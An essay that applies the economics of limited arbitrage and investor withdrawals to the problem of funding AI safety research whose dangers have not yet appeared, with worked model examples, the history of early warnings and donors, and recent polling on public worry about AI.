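# Funding AI Safety Work That Is Right Too Early

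## What it means to be right too early

A person can judge a danger or an opportunity correctly and still fail because the money or patience behind the judgement runs out before events confirm it. Financial economists have studied this problem most closely, in their work on arbitrage, which means buying something underpriced or selling something overpriced to profit when the price corrects. The limits to arbitrage are the reasons why traders who know a price is wrong cannot or will not correct it. AI safety, the field that tries to reduce dangers from artificial intelligence, has faced a similar difficulty. For much of its history, it depended on a few donors who would pay for work on a danger that nobody could yet observe.

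*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) illustrates the financial version of being right too early with a simple trade. Exchanges in London and Frankfurt each list a futures contract, an agreement to deliver something on a later date at a price fixed now. Both contracts are for the same German government bonds, with a face value of 250,000 Deutschmarks (DM), delivered on the same day. The London contract costs DM240,000 and the Frankfurt contract DM245,000. Because the bonds are the same, the two prices have to meet by the delivery date. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will gain DM5,000 by then, whatever happens to German bond prices in the meantime.

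The exchanges first require deposits of DM3,000 in London and DM3,500 in Frankfurt. If both prices soon move to DM242,500, the trader collects DM2,500 from each exchange and gets the deposits back. But suppose the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 while the London price stays the same. The trader has agreed to sell at DM245,000, so the Frankfurt exchange demands the DM5,000 difference at once. The prices must still meet eventually, and because the gap has doubled, anyone entering the trade now would earn DM10,000. A trader with enough cash can pay the difference and wait, but one without it has to close the position at a loss, even though the bet was correct from the start.

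Most such traders manage other people's money, which is the case Shleifer and Vishny studied. The investors do not understand the trade in detail. When they see a loss, they conclude that the trader may be less able than they thought, so they refuse to put in more money and may take some out. In this pattern, called performance-based withdrawal, backers add or remove money based on past results rather than the prospects of the bet. In Shleifer and Vishny's formal model of it, traders lose their funds just when the funds would earn most.

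### How long the money lasts

How long a trader can wait depends on the terms under which investors provided the money. A lock-up is a contract that bars investors from withdrawing for a fixed time, which was one to three years in the hedge funds Shleifer and Vishny had in mind. Permanent capital is money that its providers can never take back. A closed-end fund has permanent capital because investors who want to leave must sell their shares to someone else, so the fund keeps its cash. An endowment also has permanent capital, which an institution invests and spends part of each year.

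An organisation's runway is how long it can operate on the money it already holds. A group with $2 million in the bank and costs of $1 million a year has a runway of two years. Some foundations prefer a spend-down, a plan to pay out the whole fund by a set date, which makes sense if the important years are close. Whether they seem close depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some stated level, such as matching humans at most work. A donor whose wealth consists of shares in AI companies provides correlated funding, which rises and falls in value with the industry that the funded work studies or criticises.

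### Donors in the place of investors

In AI safety, the donor is in the investor's position, and the researcher or the person giving a warning is in the trader's. Years without visible danger correspond to the widening gap in Frankfurt. The researcher has made a safety bet, committing money, work or reputation to reducing a danger from AI whose reality or timing most people doubt. A period of apparent wrongness follows, in which the bet looks mistaken on the evidence its backers can see, whether or not it is. The donor usually cannot judge the technical argument directly and so looks for results, but there may be none for a decade.

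Shleifer and Vishny wrote about securities, so this is an analogy, and a loose one in places. The trader knows that the dispute over the bond contracts will end on their delivery date, but a danger from AI has no such date. A trading loss is also a definite sum, whereas a year in which nothing goes wrong is hard to interpret. If someone warns of an event that has a one-in-ten chance of happening, it probably won't happen, even if the warning was sound. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet argues that warnings in general tend to be worth giving while the probability is still low, so society has trouble deciding how much credit people should lose when their warnings do not come true.

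### Three ways an early bet ends

Early work sometimes loses its funding. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending on work explicitly aimed at the risk from machine superintelligence at $1.75 million in 2014. Almost all of it passed through two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Spending reached about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, though the figures for companies rest on rough guesses at staff time. Despite that growth, AI Impacts warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when a round of academic grants was due to end. In a field that small, losing one or two donors could have closed a research group, however good its work was.

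People who warn of a risk early can lose their reputation even while they still have funding. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to the "loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had warned that AI could spell doom for humanity. They came first among ten nominees, with 27 percent of a public vote (ITIF, 2016). The foundation's president named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, but conceded that neither was personally a Luddite. Famous men could shrug this off, but the risk was greater for working scientists. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the grantmaker, wrote that in 2013 he began meeting people who worked in AI. He gathered that many of their colleagues had no interest in such risks or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious.

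One person's lost reputation may also hurt whoever gives the next warning. *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the companion site to the AI extinction risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names this effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying that the company's chatbot was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and that others rightly dismiss it, then keep dismissing it out of habit after the facts change. This is too strong as a rule about all alarms, because American worry about AI has grown since the warnings of 2015.

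Finally, the person may give up. Shleifer and Vishny noted that a trader may sell before being forced to, for fear that a further loss would trigger a much larger withdrawal. A run of bad results may also lead the trader to stop believing in the strategy. A researcher can presumably lose faith in the same way after ten years of work on a danger that has not appeared, but such cases are hard to count because researchers also leave for better jobs. Leaving is not always a mistake, since years without harm are some evidence against a danger that people expected soon. Other people hold back from the start. Shleifer and Vishny expected traders who foresee withdrawals to place smaller initial bets, and worldspiritsockpuppet suspects that people who see real risks from AI keep quiet to avoid using up their movement's credibility on a false alarm.

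### Research and warnings, then and now

Safety bets come in two kinds, with different risks. Research that takes years to become useful needs salaries throughout, so it can fail for lack of money. A public warning costs little, but the person who makes it loses reputation if nothing follows. Both kinds came up in a May 2011 phone call, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited and released. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), said the institute's most important contribution so far was to warn of the problem. But he thought tools would be worth more, and gave the example of "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI system if it strayed from expected behaviour. He admitted that nobody could put a value on such tools without knowing how long it would be until they were needed.

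In the 2000s the warnings had little support among AI researchers. In 2008 the field's main scientific society convened a panel of leading researchers on AI's long-term future. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panel did see value in research on methods for understanding and verifying how complex systems behave. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel, later recalled in his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside the field and had struck the panel as too alarmist. He added that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had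 changed their view, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear.

Funding AI safety research still drew criticism in 2015. The journalist Dylan Matthews came away worried from a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with given resources. The reply *Effective altruism is a big tent* quotes him as saying that a movement that had mostly fought global poverty was turning to computer science research meant to prevent an AI apocalypse. The general public was less dismissive than the 2009 panel had been. In 2015, 44 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 55 percent were not worried. By 2023, the share who were at least somewhat worried had risen to 55 percent (Monmouth University, 2023).

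By late 2026, most Americans are worried about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys based on random samples and finds more negative than positive views in every one. It also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an October poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023, and 52 percent again in 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The timing fits the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but the surveys don't establish the cause.

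Worry about AI varies by party in the United States, where 53 percent of Democrats call the risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The mood is often different abroad. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked.

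Some safety bets remain unpopular even among Americans who worry about AI. The Quinnipiac question was about concern over a possibility, which is easy to grant. Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27 percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. So a person who says that extinction is likely, or that preventing it should come before prices or health care, still speaks for a minority. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* complains that many people in AI safety, above all those in policy, avoid saying such things bluntly. For example, the essayist had urged the drafters of SB 1047, a failed California bill on safety reporting, to be much more explicit about extinction. These polls asked about AI and its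 dangers, so they are poor evidence on whether the public would pay for safety research. Philanthropic funding for that research has in any case grown in 2026.

### Early or wrong

A backer often cannot tell at the time whether a bet is early or wrong. Shleifer and Vishny describe this problem for investors who give their money to a trader. A loss may come from random noise, a mispricing that has grown worse, or the trader's lack of skill, and the investor sees the same loss in each case. Withdrawing money is then a reasonable response, even though it sometimes takes funding away from the best bets.

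Karnofsky was in this position before he became a major funder of the field. GiveWell (2010), the charity evaluator he co-founded, published his view that the risks from AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. On the call with Tallinn a year later, he compared its work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He wanted some interim result to judge it by, and suggested that a group with real insight into AI should be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as translation software. Tallinn replied that this was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to have some other use. When Tallinn spoke of defusing a bomb, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, answered that there might be no bomb, or that trying to defuse it might set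 it off.

With no results to go by, Karnofsky relied on what experts thought. He later wrote for Open Philanthropy that the lack of impressive endorsements had been the most important fact about the institute for him, and that he took it as a sign of strong counterarguments he had not heard. Between 2013 and 2015 he looked for those counterarguments and found none that persuaded him. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so experts' silence had been very weak evidence. Matthews similarly writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong in 2015, and that he had trusted mainstream scientists, banks and insurers to react if the matter were serious. He now works for the grantmaker that Karnofsky once led.

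These accounts are candid, but they come from people who changed their minds after AI advanced. Someone who declined to fund work on a danger that never arrived has little reason to write an essay about it. The record before 2010 also gave a careful donor good grounds for doubt. Open Philanthropy (2016) collected old forecasts, including a 1959 guess by the mathematician I. J. Good that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which meant 1989 at the latest. Herbert Simon, in the same period, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the champion in 1997, about thirty years later than Simon predicted, but a donor in 1970 could not have known whether he was wrong about chess or only too early.

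A warning that has repeatedly failed to come true may still be early rather than wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* argues that when a threshold may lie ahead at an unknown distance, the tenth check is worth making even though the first few will probably find nothing. The post contrasts this with a person who predicts before every election that one party will abolish elections, and is wrong every time. To tell the two cases apart, a funder needs some reason to think the threshold is getting closer, which is usually the point in dispute.

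It is also unclear how much the early camp got right. Matthews says his mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously, and he does not claim that the people he criticised agreed on how dangerous it was. Even if they were right about the technology, their bet may not have been a good one. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about AI helped invent it as a safety technique, and it became essential to commercial chatbots. henryaj concedes that all this might have happened without them. A bond trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt does not risk widening the price gap in this way, because the trades push the two prices together.

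Shleifer and Vishny observed that limits on withdrawal are uncommon because they can leave investors stuck with a bad manager for a long time. They cite figures from the New York Stock Exchange's fact book for 1993, which show that closed-end funds held $20.1 billion of American shares, while ordinary mutual funds, whose investors can withdraw, held $617 billion. A donor who endows a safety organisation takes the same risk, because the donor cannot get the money back if the organisation turns out to have been wrong.

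## The economic model of limited arbitrage and how it applies to safety work

To work out how much damage withdrawals do, Shleifer and Vishny reduced the story of the losing bond trader to a model with one asset and three periods. Everyone learns the asset's true value, V, in the third period, so its price then equals V. Until then, the price depends on noise traders and arbitrageurs. Noise traders act on mistaken beliefs, which in this model are too pessimistic. Arbitrageurs know V from the start and manage money for investors, who do not trade, do not know V and see only the returns so far.

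The size of the noise traders' error is S₁ in the first period and S₂ in the second. There is one unit of the asset, and the noise traders as a group will spend V − S₁ on it. If the arbitrageurs spend D₁, the price of that single unit is what both groups spend together:

p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

With enough money, the arbitrageurs could offset all of S₁ and bring the price to V, but Shleifer and Vishny assume they have less. In the second period, the noise traders either see their mistake, which returns the price to V, or become more pessimistic. If they become more pessimistic, the arbitrageurs put everything they manage, F₂, into the asset, because they know it will be worth V one period later. The price is then p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂.

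How large F₂ is depends on the investors. If the arbitrageurs began with F₁ and invested all of it, then

F₂ = F₁ × [1 + a × (p₂/p₁ − 1)]

where p₂/p₁ − 1 is their return between the two periods and a is the investors' sensitivity to it. Suppose the arbitrageurs lose 10 percent. If a is 1, they have 10 percent less to manage, because the money is gone and nobody replaces it. If a is 1.2, they have 12 percent less, because investors have also taken out 2 percent of the original sum. The same number works in the other direction, so a gain of 10 percent increases their funds by 12 percent.

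### A worked example

Shleifer and Vishny give an example in which V is 1, the first error is 0.3, the second is 0.4, the arbitrageurs start with 0.2, and a is 1.2. The price in the first period is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90. At that price, the arbitrageurs' 0.2 buys 0.222 units, and anyone who can hold until the third period will earn 11 percent.

Then the noise traders become more pessimistic. The price and the arbitrageurs' remaining funds now depend on each other, so the two equations have to be solved together. The solution is a price of 0.7636 and funds of 0.1636. The arbitrageurs have lost 0.0303 through trading and 0.0061 through withdrawals. At the new price, their remaining funds pay for only 0.214 units, so they have had to sell some of an asset that they know for certain will return 31 percent by the next period.

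Other values of a, put into the same equations, show how much of the damage comes from the investors.

| Investors' sensitivity (a) | Price in period 2 | Funds left | Units held | Return still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (investors replace every loss) | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 25% |
| 1 (investors neither add nor remove money) | 0.771 | 0.171 | 0.222 | 30% |
| 1.2 (Shleifer and Vishny's example) | 0.764 | 0.164 | 0.214 | 31% |
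| 2 | 0.720 | 0.120 | 0.167 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

If investors replaced every loss, the price would still fall to 0.80, because the noise traders' error has grown by 0.1. If they neither added nor withdrew money, it would fall a further 0.029. The withdrawals in the original example lower it by only another 0.008. So with these numbers, the failure to replace lost money lowers the price more than three times as much as the withdrawals do. Withdrawals become the larger problem only when investors react much more strongly. At a sensitivity of 3, they withdraw all the remaining money, and the price is what it would be without informed traders.

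Arbitrageurs can protect themselves by holding back some cash. In the example, they invest everything if the chance that the error will deepen is below about 35 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, they invest only 0.174 at first, which leaves the first-period price further from the true value, at 0.874 instead of 0.90. But if the error then deepens, they can use the reserve to buy more instead of being forced to sell, and their holding rises from 0.199 to 0.227 units.

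Shleifer and Vishny thought that American bank shares in 1990 and 1991 had behaved roughly as their model describes. As the shares fell, investors who specialised in cheap stocks bought heavily. The shares kept falling, and many of these investors lost most of the money they managed and had to sell. Bank shares then did very well, but many of the funds had closed too early to benefit.

### Why sensible investors take their money out

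In the model, only the noise traders make mistakes. Investors cannot tell whether a loss reflects chance, a deepening error among the noise traders or the arbitrageur's lack of skill, so they put some weight on each. They have reason to withdraw their money if the arbitrageur lacks skill, but to stay and even add money if the error has deepened, because the remaining return has risen.

How investors react to a loss depends on what they already know about the arbitrageur's ability. If arbitrageurs differ a lot in ability, a loss is stronger evidence of low ability, and investors react more. If investors knew exactly how able each arbitrageur was, they would attribute a loss to chance or to other people's errors, and would be more hopeful about future returns. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expected investors to react more to a loss at a young fund than at one with a long record. The established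 fund still has money when prices are furthest from true value, so it earns more in the long run.

Shleifer and Vishny doubted that an arbitrageur who is sure of a 31 percent gain could keep investors by offering to cover their further losses. A firm that has just lost money may be unable to pay, and a cautious arbitrageur may not be sure enough of his own skill to make the promise. Less able rivals could make the same offer and hope to be lucky.

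Shleifer and Vishny also accepted that withdrawals might matter less than in their model. Investors may take time to react, and a fund with several different bets will not lose on all of them at once. Some arbitrageurs may have money that does not depend on past results, and if there were enough of them, they could buy when others had to sell. But Shleifer and Vishny thought such arbitrageurs would usually stay out of unfamiliar markets, because arbitrage is specialised and people rarely have the knowledge or reputation to enter a new market with other people's money.

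Making backers less sensitive can also slow a correction. If the noise traders correct their error gradually, sensitive investors see an early gain and add money, which speeds up the correction. Suppose the error in the example falls from 0.3 to 0.25 in the second period. The price would be 0.95 if investors held the arbitrageurs' funds constant, and 0.968 if the sensitivity parameter *a* were 1.2. For this reason, Shleifer and Vishny drew no general conclusion about whether sensitive investors make prices worse on average. Their claim covers only extreme cases, in which the arbitrageurs have committed all their money and the error then grows.

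### Other reasons to wait

A shortage of investors' money is only one obstacle to arbitrage. In their survey of the field, Gromb and Vayanos also list risk, limits on borrowing, and the cost of short selling (borrowing an asset and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less).

The main risk for someone who is early is that the crowd may become more wrong. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) calls this noise trader risk, because mistaken beliefs may last a long time and become more extreme before they fade. The paper's model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend forever. One always costs 1. The other exists in a limited quantity, so its price depends on what people will pay for it. If everyone were rational, it would also cost 1. But each person buys when young and has to sell when old, at a price that depends on the mood of the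 next generation. This makes the second asset risky even though its dividends are certain, so rational investors limit their bets against the people who misjudge it.

De Long and colleagues found that noise trader risk deters arbitrage only if the mistaken beliefs last about as long as investors can wait, or longer. For example, a two-year panic poses little risk to an investor who can wait 20 years.

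In one version of the model, newcomers choose a strategy by looking at recent returns, as a pension fund might when it hires a manager. Noise traders can earn more than rational investors if they are moderately optimistic, because they then hold more of the risky asset and are rewarded for bearing a risk they created. Newcomers copy them, and if noise traders already make up a large enough share of the market, they tend to take it over. When newcomers also consider each strategy's risk, the noise traders' influence shrinks. So in this model, a mistake can persist because people follow recent success.

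Arbitrageurs may also delay because they do not know when others will act. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, begin with the puzzle that professional traders often agree that a price is wrong and yet do nothing. In April 1999, the stock market valued Priceline.com, an online travel company, at $30 billion, more than all the major American airlines combined. In their model, the arbitrageurs together have enough money to correct such a price, but it moves only when a certain proportion of them have traded. They learn of the mistake one after another, none knows whether she is early or late, and holding a position costs money while she waits for the others.

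Each arbitrageur therefore waits until the expected gain from being in place covers the cost:

h × β = c

Here h is the chance per unit of time that the price will correct, β is the size of the pricing error, and c is the cost per unit of time of holding the position. If an asset is overpriced by 20 percent and a short position costs 1 percent of its price a month, an arbitrageur waits until the chance of a correction in the coming month reaches 5 percent. But that chance depends on what other arbitrageurs do, and they are also waiting.

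The delay continues even after every arbitrageur knows the price is wrong. The last one to find out thinks she may be the first, so she cannot count on the others to act. Abreu and Brunnermeier show that the wait is longer when holding costs are high, when news of the error spreads slowly, and when more arbitrageurs are needed to move the price. It is shorter when the error is large. Their model also gives arbitrageurs a reason to ignore important information that everyone else is ignoring, since there is no profit in acting on it alone. An arbitrageur who has already traded would like to announce the error, but others have reason to distrust her because she profits if they believe her. A public event is more useful because it lets people act at the same time, which is why Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, argue that news can move prices by more than its content justifies.

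Distance in time can also limit arbitrage. *Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1994) models traders who have private information about a distant event but can hold a position only for a limited period. Such a trader will buy only if another informed trader is likely to push the price up before he has to sell. When the event is far away, this requires a long chain of informed traders, so they don't buy until the event is close enough.

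### Why funds let their investors leave

Permanent capital would solve much of this problem, but most funds do not have it. Stein (2005), in *Why Are Most Funds Open-End?*, explains this by competition between managers. Open-end funds let investors withdraw their money. If all funds were closed-end and only managers knew whether they were skilled, a skilled manager could attract more money by letting investors withdraw. An unskilled manager would gain little from the same offer, because investors would leave as soon as they saw poor results. Investors can therefore treat the offer as evidence of skill.

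The unskilled managers then have to follow, because investors would suspect that a fund that stays closed has an unskilled manager. Every fund ends up open, and investors are no better than before at telling the managers apart. Stein calls the underlying reluctance "commitment aversion".

He illustrates the cost with an example in which a quarter of managers have good ideas and can choose between two trades. The slow trade is certain to triple the money if held to the end, but has a one-in-ten chance of being worthless halfway through. The smooth trade gains 46 percent and never shows a loss. The other managers have 95 cents of each dollar left at the halfway point and 60 cents at the end. If all funds are closed, the good managers choose the slow trade, and investors get back $1.20 on average for every dollar. If all funds are open, a bad result halfway would make the good managers look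 unskilled, so they put only 5 percent of their money into the slow trade, and investors get back $1.10.

Investors' right to withdraw their money is not always harmful. When Stein changed one number so that the slow trade could fall no lower than 90 cents at the halfway point, good managers put half their money into it, investors could still leave bad managers, and the average return rose to $1.27. Permanent capital is therefore most useful for bets that may look terrible before they succeed.

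Stein also explains that Warren Buffett escapes the race by investing through a company whose shareholders cannot withdraw money, which he can do because people already know from his reputation that he is skilled. Ordinary businesses escape it too. In 1999 the manager of an overpriced internet company could bet against the bubble by selling new shares in the company. If prices kept rising, the company still had the cash, and nobody forced it to close.

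### Where a safety bet differs from a trade

Stein's argument about competition among investment funds may also apply to AI safety research. A research group that asks for ten years of funding could look as if it fears a yearly review, while a group that accepts one-year grants looks confident. But AI safety has had few donors. Unlike any single investor in a market of thousands, a large donor could offer long grants to every group it supports, so no group would have to risk looking afraid of review by asking for one.

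The hardest assumption to apply to AI safety is that the arbitrageurs are right. Shleifer and Vishny assumed that arbitrageurs know an asset's fundamental value, V, in order to study how a correct bet can fail. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about AI, and some safety bets will turn out to be mistaken however long funders wait. The model can explain how sound work might lose its funding, but a group can't cite its lost funding as evidence that its work was sound.

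Shleifer and Vishny discuss bets that pay off only on average, such as buying shares that are cheap relative to a company's assets. This strategy beat the American market in about 60 percent of single years and much more reliably over five years, so an investor who judged it after one year could easily have rejected it. They expected arbitrageurs, especially those with short records, to avoid such bets. A researcher whose work can prove its worth only over decades is in a worse position than these arbitrageurs.

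Safety work also lacks a market price. An investor in the model can see that an arbitrageur has lost 15 percent, while a donor to a safety group has to judge its progress from papers, new staff and the opinions of other experts. So nobody can measure *a* for donors the way an economist can for investors, by comparing a fund's returns with the money flowing in and out. A widening error is also harder to recognise. An arbitrageur knows that the remaining profit has grown when a bond becomes cheaper, but a researcher has no such number to show a donor when people lose interest in a danger.

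Backers of safety work also have no set date on which everyone will learn the truth. De Long and colleagues point out that in their simplest model a known final date would remove the risk, because investors could wait for it. Dow and Gorton's traders stay out of a bet when its date is far away, so a danger with no date should discourage backers even more. Abreu and Brunnermeier's arbitrageur does best to trade just before the correction, when the holding costs are lowest, but a researcher who started just before a dangerous system appeared would probably be too late to help. If every researcher is late, the work won't be done when it is needed, whereas a price eventually corrects even if every arbitrageur is late.

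Waiting also costs a research group money. An arbitrageur whose investors neither add nor remove money can keep the same holding, as the second row of the table shows. A research group whose funders do the same still has to pay salaries, and it closes when its money runs out. This expense is closer to the holding cost in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model than to the bond trader's sudden demand for cash. A safety group never has to pay someone DM5,000 because opinion has moved against it, but fails more slowly, when a grant ends and nobody renews it. In the worked example, too, most of the harm investors did came from money they failed to replace.

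An arbitrageur who is right earns a profit that can fund the next bet, and the public gets more accurate prices as a by-product. The benefits of safety work go to everyone, so a researcher who prevents a disaster and the donor who funded the work collect almost nothing. Safety work therefore offers no 31 percent return to attract outsiders who care only about money, and no profit to rebuild the funds of people who were right. But a donor does not need the money back. Investors have bills to pay and other funds to choose from, while a donor who wants the danger to shrink can reasonably wait as long as the work still seems the best way to achieve that.

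A warning that prevents harm can also look mistaken, because the harm never happens. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015) describe a similar problem in finance. In November 2000, news reports said that Coca-Cola was in talks to buy the food company Quaker Oats. Coca-Cola's shares fell 8 percent that day and 2 percent the next, as investors decided that the purchase was a bad idea. The board then rejected the deal, possibly because of the fall, and the day after that the shares rose 8 percent. Investors who had sold short because they thought the deal would destroy value lost money, although they may have been right and may have helped to stop it.

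Edmans and colleagues modeled this effect and found that it discourages people from trading on bad news. Speculators who sell on bad news encourage the company to correct its mistake, which raises the value of the shares they just sold, whereas buying on good news encourages the company to invest more, which raises the value of the shares they just bought. Bad news therefore reaches prices more slowly than good news. By analogy, people who expect to be punished for a successful warning will give fewer warnings. But unlike a short seller, someone who warned about AI to prevent a disaster gets what they wanted when the warning succeeds, even if their reputation suffers.

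In Shleifer and Vishny's model, arbitrageurs cannot change the true value, V. The price returns to V in the third period whatever they do, so withdrawing only costs them and their investors money. Withdrawing money from safety research, however, may change the outcome. When a team breaks up, some of its knowledge is lost, and a donor who arrives three years later cannot simply buy the same position at a lower price. Withdrawing money might also reduce the danger if the work speeds up the technology, as some people believe training on human feedback does.

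### Does neglect make a further dollar worth more?

The model's most attractive idea for a donor is that a bet improves as others abandon it. If V is fixed, the remaining return is V/p − 1, so when the price falls from 0.90 to 0.7636, the return rises from 11 to 31 percent. People sometimes make a similar claim about neglected causes, but that claim depends on more assumptions.

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky separates three things that people often mean when they call a market efficient. A price is efficient if nobody can know that it is too high or too low. A market is inexploitable if outsiders cannot profit from any errors in its prices, as with overpriced houses that nobody can sell short. A field is adequate if it has no obvious, cheap way to do a great deal of good that everyone has overlooked. AI safety could be inexploitable for people who want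 to make money and still be inadequate. Donors are well placed to act on that because they want the work done and do not need a profit.

The market for funding good works might also be adequate, in which case neglect would be a bad sign. GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), by Karnofsky, suggests thinking about good works as a "broad market" in which the rewards are not always financial. If that market worked well, other people would already have taken the best opportunities, and most of those left would be poor. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Market efficiency of philanthropy* gives reasons to doubt that it works so well. It suggests that protection against global catastrophes may be underfunded because people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, or because the case for the work is hard to understand. It also summarises an argument by the AI researcher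 Paul Christiano that philanthropists neglect work that will not reliably look good in retrospect. This is close to Shleifer and Vishny's point about arbitrageurs, since in both cases a backer avoids a good bet because of how it may look afterwards.

The value of another dollar depends on three things: the probability that the danger is real and the work will be ready in time, how much the dollar reduces the danger if so, and what is at stake. A dollar reduces the danger more in a neglected field if returns diminish, which happens when donors pay for the most useful work first. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of total spending reduces the danger by the same amount. The value of another dollar is then inversely proportional to what others spend. AI Impacts estimates that spending on the field nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, so under this assumption a dollar in 2014 would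 have bought nearly four times as much safety as one in 2016.

That calculation leaves the probability unchanged, but neglect may be a reason to lower it, because other donors may have looked into the danger and found little reason to worry. If a dollar buys four times as much but the donor should cut the probability by more than three quarters, neglect has made the bet worse. This cannot happen in the arbitrage model, because the arbitrageurs know V and learn nothing from other people's doubts. A donor can meet the condition only by finding out why others stayed away. Their doubts are strong evidence against the argument if they examined it and found a flaw, but weak evidence if they never examined it.

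Returns may also fail to diminish when a field is very small. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, arbitrageurs achieve nothing until enough of them have traded, and research may have a similar threshold. If a group needs $1 million a year to produce anything useful, the first $500,000 is wasted unless someone else provides the rest. If one donor leaves, the other donor's money then becomes less valuable, whereas in Shleifer and Vishny's example the remaining return rises. Money also cannot buy much research in a year when there is nobody suitable to hire, however neglected the subject is.

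Finally, the donor has to consider how much others will spend later, and whether their money will run short when the donor's does. *Against much financial risk tolerance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adjusts for this in philanthropy generally. According to the post, the effect is probably small from year to year, because much of the spending by donors outside effective altruism does not follow the stock market closely, but it could be important for money spent many decades from now. The effect could be larger for AI safety if its main donors all hold shares in AI companies. If those shares fell, these donors would all have less to give at once, and a dollar that one of them had kept in something else would do the most good then.

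These conditions are easiest to meet in a field that already has working groups and trained researchers, when a donor leaves for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. The groups then have useful work they cannot pay for, and a new donor can get good value, much like the arbitrageur who still has cash when the price reaches 0.7636. The conditions are hardest to meet in a field that nobody has entered. A donor there does not know whether others have overlooked the danger or have good reason to ignore it, and a small grant may not be enough to find out.

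## Evidence from financial markets

If withdrawals push traders out of correct bets, funds whose investors cannot leave quickly should keep their positions through losses and recover more afterwards. Economists can test this because funds differ in how quickly they let investors withdraw. Most tests support the model, but they cover delays of months or a few years, while funders of AI safety work may have to wait decades.

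### Funds that restrict withdrawals

Hombert and Thesmar (2014), in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage*, studied hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people. Their data had 4,426 yearly observations of individual funds from 1994 to 2007. Some funds had a lock-up, a period after investing when investors can't withdraw their money, which averaged 12 months. Others required notice before a withdrawal or paid out only on fixed dates. Even so, investors could withdraw the average dollar within about three months, or eight and a half months at funds with lock-ups.

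Lock-ups reduced withdrawals in bad years, meaning years when a fund returned less than short-term US government debt. Because of a bad year, investors withdrew an extra 13 percent of assets from funds without a lock-up, compared with about 7 percent from funds with one.

Some funds made investors wait at least three months for their money, counting both the notice period and the wait for a payout date. A bad year raised the next year's expected return at these funds by 1.4 percentage points but lowered it by 3.9 points at funds that paid out sooner. After a year with a return above 20 percent, the longer wait made no clear difference. The model predicts this asymmetry, because investors do not rush to leave a fund that has just done well.

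An ordinary fund may not be able to gain five points by restricting withdrawals. In Hombert and Thesmar's version of the model, managers choose their restrictions, and those who trade where prices can fall furthest choose the strictest. Their returns may rebound more because their prices had further to recover. Adjusting for each fund's strategy shrank the gap from 5.3 to 4.0 points, and the gap for lock-ups alone from 4.3 to 2.5, which could be chance. In monthly data the pattern reversed, probably because funds with restrictions hold assets that rarely trade, so their reported values are slow to reflect losses.

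*Share restrictions and asset pricing* (Aragon, 2007) gives a larger estimate, finding that hedge funds with lock-ups earned about 4 to 7 percent a year more than funds without them. Aragon argued that managers who don't have to return money at short notice can buy assets that are hard to sell, which tend to pay more. This is a benefit of stable money, but managers can get it without being right before other people are. The dissertation *Three Essays on Investments* reports that nearly one in five hedge funds changed their terms between 2007 and 2012, and that such changes explain 18 percent of Aragon's premium.

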